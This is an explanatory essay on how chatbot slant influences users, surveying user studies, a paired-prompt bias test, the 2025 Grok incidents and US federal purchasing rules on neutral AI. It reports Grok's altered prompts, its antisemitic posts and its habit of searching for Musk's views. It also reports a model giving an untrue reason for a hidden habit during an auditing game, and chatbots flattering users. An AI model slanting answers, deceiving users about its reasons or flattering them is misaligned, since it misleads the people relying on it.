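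In the first experiment, participants who had an AI assistant consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93 per cent of the time and incorrect advice 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, such as the arithmetic, but keep reasoning for themselves.

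The 80 per cent figure overstates how often the assistant misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles, and participants consulted it on 53 per cent of them. If it affected only those puzzles, participants lost about 27 right answers per 100 consultations. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have made the same mistake alone. Some may also have checked the explanation and found it convincing, rather than simply surrendering their judgement.

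Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the assistant was wrong. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ for one that is usually right.

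People were more likely to follow the wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a reasoning test. People who enjoy effortful thinking also solved more of the puzzles on which the assistant was faulty. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them more accurate.

In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. But they were also better at the puzzles. With a faulty assistant, they still scored 19 points lower than they did alone, compared with 12 points lower for the group without rewards. Those gaps are imprecise because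 each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant, but they don't suggest that rewards and feedback reduced the damage.

All these puzzles had right answers, which questions of value often lack. Participants who doubted an answer could redo the sum, and some received feedback after every answer. If the applicant sends the smoother letter on a chatbot's advice, she gets no feedback showing that she used the wrong criterion, and a rejection could have many other causes. People may therefore notice a wrong criterion less often than a wrong sum, though they may notice it more often if they guard their values more closely than their arithmetic.

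### Noticing a political slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested people on questions that involve values. They gave 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as a form of marriage that is harder to end, before and after asking the chatbot about them. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, again deciding before and after the conversation.

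Participants generally moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own party's views. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so this is evidence of a temporary shift at most.

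Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54 per cent later said it was probably or definitely biased. Their views shifted about as far as those of people who had not noticed. But people who guessed would have been right about half the time, so the 54 per cent may include little real detection. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how many users of the neutral chatbot suspected a bias. The groups were also small, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from noticing.

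The evidence that knowing about AI protects people is similarly weak. About 40 per cent of participants said they knew more about AI than the general population. Among Democrats, those who said this were less affected on one of the two kinds of topic. Two results in the budget task also suggested a smaller effect, but they were not statistically significant. With so many comparisons, the one significant result could be due to chance. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it higher may differ in other ways. Fisher and colleagues recommend education about AI, but they describe this finding as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

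Users find slant especially hard to detect when it matches their own. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports that people judged slant in media texts less accurately when they agreed with the statement, even with visual markers on the text. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants less often noticed that a chatbot disagreed with them when it was presented as being on their side. The chatbot's polite tone may have contributed.

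Telling people about a chatbot's slant can make them resist it without helping them judge it. The brief warnings in the autocomplete experiment had no significant effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried a more pointed warning, telling some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Participants then discussed an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves.

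The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28 per cent, and people who saw it argued back more. But ChatGPT had been instructed to be truthful and was presenting the economists' consensus, so the warning mainly made people resist information that was probably good. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave suggests a better standard, that people should benefit from AI when it is right and lose nothing when it is wrong. General suspicion protects people when AI is wrong, but it also keeps them from benefiting when it is right.

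### Why a general impression is unreliable

A regular user's growing sense that a chatbot has become worse or less fair may not be a sign of slant, because it can arise when the model has not changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how this can happen, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout.

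When people judged the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17 per cent. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share went from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent and rose in every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

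Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as better models appeared. The trend remained after they controlled for the questions' language and difficulty, though questions may have become harder in ways those controls missed. They also identified voters by network address, so everyone in an office could be counted as one voter. Whatever the cause, people's verdicts on single answers drifted while their side-by-side comparisons stayed steady, which is a good reason to look for a slant by comparing answers.

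Reputation also affects ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT and Claude models on three tasks, including a message to an employer. Some read an accurate description of their model, while others read one that made it sound better or worse than it was. People who expected a better model started with a higher opinion of it, and using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of their work depended on the model they used, not on how it was described.

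During the session, people's opinions changed according to whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of the work did not significantly predict the change, but the measure of quality was noisy and could have hidden a real connection. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, much as the human raters' scores correlated with one another.

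A user's good impression of an adviser doesn't show that the adviser influenced them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

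### Writing down criteria before asking

If the applicant writes "a frank account of one project matters more than covering every point" before she asks which letter is better, the chatbot has less opportunity to supply its own criterion. Few studies have directly tested whether stating a criterion first helps, but a tool called COTRACE gives some reason to expect that it does.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces COTRACE, a tool for finding out which decisions in a collaboration came from the AI. It uses language models to divide a conversation into goals and small, checkable requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. It traces each requirement to the message that introduced it and to any earlier message that prompted it. In 638 real conversations, users did at least three-quarters of the goal-setting, but the models'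 share grew as the decisions became more specific.

The researchers also ran simulations in which one AI played the user and another the assistant. The assistant introduced 31 per cent of the requirements in ordinary conversations and 70 per cent when the simulated user gave only vague directions. Real users may react differently, for example by objecting to requirements they dislike. Counting requirements also gives a rest stop as much weight as the choice of city. Still, the result fits the case of the applicant who asks only which letter is better.

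Ten people planned trips with a chatbot and examined their own conversations in COTRACE. Nine said they noticed something they had missed, and one said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On a five-point scale, they lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions, but on average they gave themselves slightly more credit and the chatbot slightly less. Users had therefore misjudged the chatbot's influence on the goals, sometimes by overestimating it. Some may have copied the tool's figures instead of reconsidering.

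COTRACE shows where a requirement came from, but not whether it is slanted or whether the user would endorse it. Two teaching assistants who used it to review students' conversations drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. One scored a student's assignment 0 and the other left it at 100. A list of the chatbot's decisions would give the applicant questions to answer herself, such as whether she wanted the letter to sound confident.

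A simpler aid is a description of the chatbot's values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote essays with AI support. Those who first saw an overview of the values ascribed to the AI took on average 20 per cent less of their essay from it. They relied on the AI less, but this doesn't show that they rejected the parts of its text they would have disagreed with.

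### Drafting first and giving reasons

In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw advises forming an answer first and then using AI to challenge or refine it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) partly supports this. When people had enough time, those who got access to a chatbot late in the task best maintained the quality of their essays, but late access helped little under time pressure.

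However, writing a first draft does not stop a chatbot from shifting a person's judgement. Fisher's participants all recorded an opinion or a budget before the conversation and still moved towards the chatbot's position. The draft is more useful as a record. If the applicant keeps her plain letter, she can see that the chatbot removed the sentence about what went wrong and ask herself whether she agrees with the change.

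*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the further step of having users give reasons for their decisions about a chatbot's suggestions. Students at an American university wrote a short research proposal and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison decided on each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a reason each time.

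Students who gave no reasons accepted 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions, even though they had a draft of their own to defend, while those who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent. Both groups accepted most of the sound suggestions (81 and 86 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance). Unlike the warning about political bias, this exercise reduced the influence of bad advice without reducing that of good advice.

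Students' written reasons were often thin, defending flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding" or repeating the benefits listed in the AI's output. Students who rejected suggestions were best at identifying flaws in logic. They had more trouble explaining flaws that depended on context, as with a suggestion to put the main hypothesis after a long background section. That suggestion is the closest to a slanted criterion, because it puts a smooth build-up ahead of stating the point early. Students who had to give reasons also accepted it less often, so requiring reasons may help users detect slanted criteria as well as errors.

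### Questioning the chatbot

Asking a chatbot for the strongest opposing case can bring out arguments that its first answer omitted. Models nearly always complied with this request in the Swedish election study, but in the small pilot on business strategy, Claude often failed to. Even a good opposing case doesn't show which side the chatbot would have favoured by default, and the user still has to decide how much weight to give each argument.

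A user has to know what the model's default is to instruct it against that default. Rewording had little effect on strategy advice, but political answers seem easier to change. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Democratic or Republican voters through its memory and custom instructions, and its answers to questions on other topics changed. A user who writes "don't be biased towards polished letters" may also get a different answer, but can't tell whether the instruction removed the preference, reduced it or reversed it.

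Asking a chatbot to explain itself is easy, but it is an unreliable test for hidden preferences. In the replication of Anthropic's auditing game, the model gave a harmless but untrue reason for its habit. Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. The faulty answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments came with a rationale, and some of Tao's students repeated the AI's reasons. Users can learn more from an explanation by testing its claims. If the chatbot says it preferred the smoother letter because it answers every point in the advertisement, the applicant can add the missing points to the plain one and ask again in a new chat. If the chatbot still prefers the smoother letter, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

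### Consulting a second model or a person

If two chatbots disagree, the user can infer that at least one answer depends on the model. Agreement is much less informative, because leading models share many defaults. The choice of a second model can also introduce bias. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, 89 per cent of liberals and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the one that shared their politics. Users who choose a second chatbot this way are likely to have the first one's opinion confirmed.

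People have slants too, but their slants vary more than chatbots' do, and some people know the standards of a particular community. A recruiter at a housing charity can tell an applicant what that charity looks for, which a chatbot can only infer. The evidence that consulting people corrects a chatbot's slant is mostly indirect. In the Nvidia experiment, talking with colleagues moved forecasts in the opposite direction from consulting ChatGPT. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, however, human advisers shared fewer facts and gave fewer reasons than the chatbots, and participants trusted them less. Someone who hears from both may therefore give the person's view too little weight, even when the person knows more.

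The best human source for a factual claim is often a document. Someone reading a chatbot's summary of the Seattle strike can open a historian's account and look for events that the summary left out. This takes longer than asking another chatbot, but it can reveal an omission that both chatbots share.

### Practising judgement

Most of these methods depend on the user already having a standard to apply. *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, by Bearman and colleagues, proposes three ways for universities to help students develop one. Students can judge what an AI produces, judge how they used the AI to produce it, or make their own judgements and have an AI assess them. The paper recommends doing this through existing formative assessment, which gives students feedback while they are still learning.

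A careers class could rank five cover letters and write down its reasons before seeing a chatbot's ranking, then discuss each difference with a recruiter. In a second exercise, students could search their own chats for where the chatbot first supplied a criterion. The third approach, in which a chatbot assesses students' judgement, needs more care because the chatbot may rate them higher for sharing its defaults.

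The proposal is conceptual and reports no trial. Tao's results suggest that students need practice that covers the subject as well as the technology, since they missed some flaws for lack of knowledge of the field.

### A test with 20 pairs of questions

A user who suspects a particular slant can run a small paired-prompt test. Suppose a man thinks his chatbot favours buying a home over renting one. He writes 20 different situations, such as "I'm 30, I may move in five years, and I've decided to rent. Is that sensible?" He copies each one, changes "rent" to "buy", and compares the replies. A sycophantic chatbot will tend to approve of whatever he says he has decided, but that should affect both versions, so the comparison can still reveal a preference.

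He asks all 40 questions in fresh chats, with memory and custom instructions switched off. Otherwise the chatbot may adapt its answers to the information it has about him, as ChatGPT did in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*. He could repeat the test with those features on to see the answers he personally gets.

He also needs a scoring rule before he sees any answers. He could count the reasons each answer gives for the plan and subtract the reasons against it. He would then treat the version with the higher score as the one that fared better, and leave out ties. It helps if a friend who doesn't know what he suspects does the counting.

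Suppose there are no ties and buying fares better in 16 of the 20 pairs. If the chatbot had no preference, each pair would be like a coin toss. Twenty tosses have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes. In 6,196 of these, buying wins at least 16 times, and in another 6,196 renting does. The probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is therefore 12,392 / 1,048,576, or about 0.012. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so he has fairly good evidence of a preference.

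With 20 pairs, only a split of 15 to 5 or wider is significant, so he could conclude little from a narrower one. The table shows how often the test would produce a significant split, depending on how often buying would fare better across a very large number of such pairs.

| True rate at which buying fares better | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 50% (no preference) | 4% |
| 60% | 13% |
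| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

A small test can therefore reveal a strong slant, but it can't show that a model is unbiased. If buying won 12 pairs to 8, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent, a range that includes both no preference and a strong preference for buying. He would need about 200 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 60 per cent.

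The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty versions of the same situation would mostly show how the chatbot handles that situation. If he tested ten topics on which the chatbot had no preference, he would still have about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. He should repeat a surprising result with new questions before he believes it.

A significant result shows a slant relative to equal treatment, which may be the wrong baseline because buying could be the better choice in most of the situations he happened to write. The count also doesn't show how large the difference was in each pair, so he should reread the answers to see whether the chatbot discouraged renters or only gave buyers one more reason.

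Testing 200 pairs of questions would take 400 separate chats, which few people would do by hand. A program could send the questions through the developer interface, but the answers there can differ from those in the app.

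## Making developers disclose and correct a slant

A user who has found a slant can try to work around it, but only the developer can correct the model for everyone. Developers have sometimes acted under public pressure, and the US government now tries to make them act through its contracts. Elon Musk's company xAI came under public pressure several times in 2025 over its chatbot, Grok. People on the social network X can tag Grok in a post and it replies publicly, so strangers can read and compare its answers.

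### What users caught Grok doing

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. It mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction and said the company reversed the change when users pointed it out. His confirmation mattered because a chatbot can invent instructions when asked about them.

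The next slant was easier to spot because it appeared in replies to unrelated questions. In mid-May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. If the instruction had affected only answers about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice the slant.

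xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. It also set up a team to watch for bad replies around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. But xAI did not reveal who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* points out. The only detailed account of the instruction came from Grok, which was not a reliable source.

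In early July, xAI added lines to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Journalists at The Verge reported the new wording. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". Users' screenshots preserved the evidence after the posts disappeared. xAI temporarily took the chatbot offline.

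xAI and Musk gave three explanations. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI then said that a software update on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. It removed the code responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* explains that these instructions led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

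All three explanations could be partly right, because an instruction can bring out something a model learned in pretraining, especially when users provoke the model. But they call for different repairs. Deleting an instruction takes minutes, while changing what a model has learned may require new training. Someone could measure how much the old instructions contributed only by giving the same model the same posts with and without those instructions. Outsiders couldn't do this at the time because they didn't have the full instructions.

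Publishing the prompts had not solved that problem. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published history was missing one of the lines xAI blamed, which told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people. xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

### A slant that was not in the prompt

Within days of the antisemitic posts, xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. This time they could see the evidence in the interface, which displayed the model's searches and a summary of its reasoning. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in an answer about Israel and the Palestinians concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 truth seeking AI consults Musk's stance on sensitive topics*. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour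 on several other topics.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying for an account to check whether the chatbot consulted Musk's posts. He asked for a one-word answer to "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict". Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When he changed "who do you" to "who should one", it exceeded the one-word limit and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". Because the answer varied between runs, a single screenshot could not show how often Grok consulted Musk's posts.

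The system prompt instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, looked for Musk's because it could identify him as the owner of xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation. It added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

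Publishing the prompt helped users rule out an explicit instruction in it, but couldn't show them the cause. The new instruction dealt with the searches, which users could see. A model that has learned Musk's opinions from its training text could still repeat them without searching, leaving no citations to alert users. Checking the fix would therefore require comparing both the answers and the searches from before and after it.

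### Rerunning old prompts

The New York Times used xAI's published system prompts to test how changes to them affected Grok's political answers. Its reporters used the developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, repeating them with prompts xAI had used at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the answers moved to the right. For example, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but took a position when given the July prompt.

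This is better evidence than a collection of screenshots, because the reporters chose the questions and could repeat them. But it shows how Grok behaved in the past only if the underlying model and the rest of the software stayed the same, and the published prompt was the one in use. The July episode and the unreadable tokens that Convovo later found in its requests to Grok are both reasons to doubt the last condition.

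xAI has also published documents known as model cards, which describe a model's training, tests and known risks. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, found little in them about slant. The card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias and sycophancy but gave no useful detail about how xAI had reduced them, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". By then Grok was in use across the US government, including on a Defense Department platform that more than three million people can access. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had complained to the White House budget office that this broke the government's own rule on neutral AI.

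### The US purchasing rule

President Trump signed that rule, Executive Order 14319, on 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) contains the full text. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
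- Ideological neutrality means that models are nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A developer can meet the last condition in two ways while its model remains slanted. It can disclose the judgement, since the order lets vendors comply by revealing a system prompt, specification or test results. It may also comply without disclosure if the slant was not encoded "intentionally", and perhaps nobody intended a slant that built up from pretraining text and thousands of small rating decisions. The order's broader demand for neutral tools could still cover such a model, but the order does not say how to measure neutrality.

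In memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget office's director set out how agencies should apply the order (Vought, 2025). Agencies must request four things whenever they buy a language model and may ask for more if the planned use calls for it.

| Disclosure | When agencies request it | What it could show about a slant |
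|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Little, because it mainly lists permitted uses |
| Model, system or data card | Always | Known biases, if the developer reports them |
| Guides for users | Always | Advice on prompts that avoid known problems |
| A way to send feedback | Always | Answers that users consider slanted |
| Training steps and system prompts | For closer scrutiny | Instructions about disputed questions |
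| Bias tests and their methods | For closer scrutiny | Results of paired-prompt tests |
| Controls for the agency | For closer scrutiny | Differences between models, and sources of answers |
| Changes by a reseller | For closer scrutiny | Filters or instructions that the original developer did not add |

Under the memorandum, agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding a model's weights. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the executive order, charge the vendor for removing the system. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rule to them where they can.

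### How agencies have applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the two principles into a detailed contract clause. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the system's default answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and give users a way to report bad answers. If the department finds a systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at no extra cost. The contractor must check compliance every year. The department can withhold payment if the contractor doesn't fix a violation in time.

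This clause largely closes the gap left by "intentionally", because it covers the model's behaviour as well as the developer's intentions. But it conflicts with the truth-seeking principle, because a model that never disadvantages any viewpoint could not tell a user that a false viewpoint is false. The letter doesn't explain which principle takes priority. It also excludes the department's management and operating contracts, for which it promises separate guidance.

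The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, wrote several drafts of its AI procurement rules. An early draft would have let the government test models for bias without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A contractor that failed such a test would have had no way to check whether the questions were fair.

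Suppliers objected that they often resell models they did not build. A contractors' association said its members could not "guarantee model neutrality", and the software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's model does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The objection has some force, since a reseller can change the system prompt but may have no access to the weights or training data. It is weaker against a duty to test and report, because a reseller can send a model paired prompts as easily as anyone else.

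The version that became mandatory on 19 October 2026 requires less. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this version drops the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially worsens bias. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

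The Pentagon followed on 20 October with model wording for tenders and contracts, which its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The three sets of instructions therefore set different tests of neutrality or leave the choice to individual buyers. All three came after the March deadline, although the agencies may have had interim policies.

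Hickok mainly criticizes the budget memorandum for relying on vendors to test their own models, which gives them a reason to choose flattering tests. GSA's right to run its own tests partly addresses this. She also objects that complaints go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. The memorandum directs agencies to set up their own reporting process for staff, but it doesn't guarantee one for the public. The executive order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

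Existing contracts are another gap, since agencies need to amend them only "to the extent practicable" and, at the latest, before extending them. In September 2025, xAI signed an 18-month agreement to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. If the government waited until that agreement ended, in about March 2027, to amend it, the rule would expire about nine months later.

### Who decides what counts as ideological?

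The order's definition of DEI shows why critics distrust a government definition of neutrality. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which a truth-seeking model should avoid, but also "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a chatbot whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently because of race, an answer that reports evidence of discrimination could satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle but appear to violate its neutrality principle. A vendor that wanted to keep its contract might train the model to avoid the subject, which would also be a slant.

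In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the requirement (EPIC, 2026). They argued that nobody had defined ideological neutrality or explained how to measure it, so an administration could use its own tests to press developers towards its own politics. The revised clause reduces that risk but does not end it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the four groups, supports testing for bias but worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean whatever officials dislike. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of the groups, as saying that the revised clause has "less opportunity for political weaponization" than earlier drafts.

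The administration replies in the order itself that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Any buyer may specify what it wants, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The government also has a stronger reason than most buyers to ask for nonpartisan tools, because its staff serve people of every party.

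That reply addresses the charge of direct censorship better than that of indirect influence. Training a separate model for federal customers is expensive, so a developer might change the model that everyone uses. It could instead give the government version its own system prompt, but a prompt may not remove a preference learned in training. The coalition's warning is a prediction, and the coalition doesn't identify a public model that a developer has changed to satisfy the rule. Hickok has the opposite worry, that officials will overlook a slant they don't mind, and cites the continued expansion of Grok. The public can't judge whether she is right, because the government hasn't published the results of any tests it ran on Grok before deploying it.

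Both risks would be smaller if agencies published their test questions, their scoring rules and the results for every model they buy. Critics could then check whether an agency had chosen a convenient baseline or judged one supplier more leniently. Agencies would need to withhold some questions until after each test, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

### What an ordinary user can invoke

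Someone who isn't a federal employee has weaker tools. A thumbs-down records that a user disliked an answer, but not which baseline the answer departed from, and the company doesn't have to reply. Custom instructions can change answers only for the user who sets them. If a user switches to a rival, the company loses a customer but doesn't learn why, and the rival's chatbot may have the same slant.

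European law gives users more, though none of its main digital laws contains a general right to a neutral answer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers who break these rules. A summary can show that a developer relied heavily on certain websites, but not how raters' preferences or a system prompt shaped the answers.

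The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which can include their past conversations. They can also ask the company to correct false statements about them, and complain to a national regulator if it refuses. This helps a man whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a criminal, but not a reader who thinks a summary of the Seattle strike is unfair to the strikers, because the summary contains no personal data about her.

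The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks, including those to public debate and elections. Users can complain to a national authority. X is on the Commission's list of these services, so the law can apply to Grok's public replies there. A separate chatbot faces the strictest duties only if the Commission classes it, or its search function, as a very large service. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of Grok on X under this law, but the main concern was sexualised images of real people, not political slant.

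| Route | What the user gets | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | A chance to register dislike | Nobody |
| Custom instructions | Different answers for that user | Nobody |
| Switching | Another model's defaults | Nobody |
| AI Act | A public summary of training content | The developer, to the Commission |
| GDPR | Copies and corrections of personal data | The company, then a regulator |
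| Digital Services Act | A complaint about an online service | A national authority |

Regulators can also investigate without waiting for a complaint. In October 2025, about a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of four chatbots as voting advisers. It gave them profiles of invented voters whose views matched particular parties and compared the recommendations with established Dutch voting guides. In 56 per cent of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the share was over 80 per cent. Some smaller parties hardly ever came first, even when the profile matched their positions.

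No single voter could have discovered this. A left-wing voter who got GroenLinks-PvdA would probably have found the answer reasonable, and would not have known that voters closer to other left-wing parties got it too. The test also had a clear baseline, because each profile was built to match a particular party's positions. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving it. Checking that a chatbot refuses to give voting advice is easier than checking that its advice is fair, but a refusal removes the advice along with the slant.

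### What a workable challenge needs

Challenging a slant starts with a record of the output. A screenshot was enough to prove that Grok had praised Hitler, but a developer investigating a subtler slant needs the full prompt, the answer, the date, the model's name and the settings, including memory and web search. The record should also include any searches the chatbot displays, since these were the main evidence that Grok 4 was consulting Musk's views.

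The complaint also has to state a baseline. If a user says only that the chatbot is biased against renting, the company can reply that buying is often sensible. The man who tested 20 pairs of questions about renting and buying can say that he expected equal treatment and that buying fared better in 16 pairs, although the situations were otherwise identical. The company can still dispute the baseline or the scoring, but it has a specific claim to answer.

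Developers must also have a duty to respond to complaints. xAI acted quickly in 2025 because its chatbot had embarrassed it in front of millions of people, but a chatbot's mild preference for buying homes is unlikely to attract as much attention. The Department of Energy's clause comes closest to creating such a duty, since it combines user reports and free repairs with the threat of withheld payment. A consumer version could require large chatbot companies to give a reasoned reply to any complaint that includes a reproducible test, and let a regulator review the reply.

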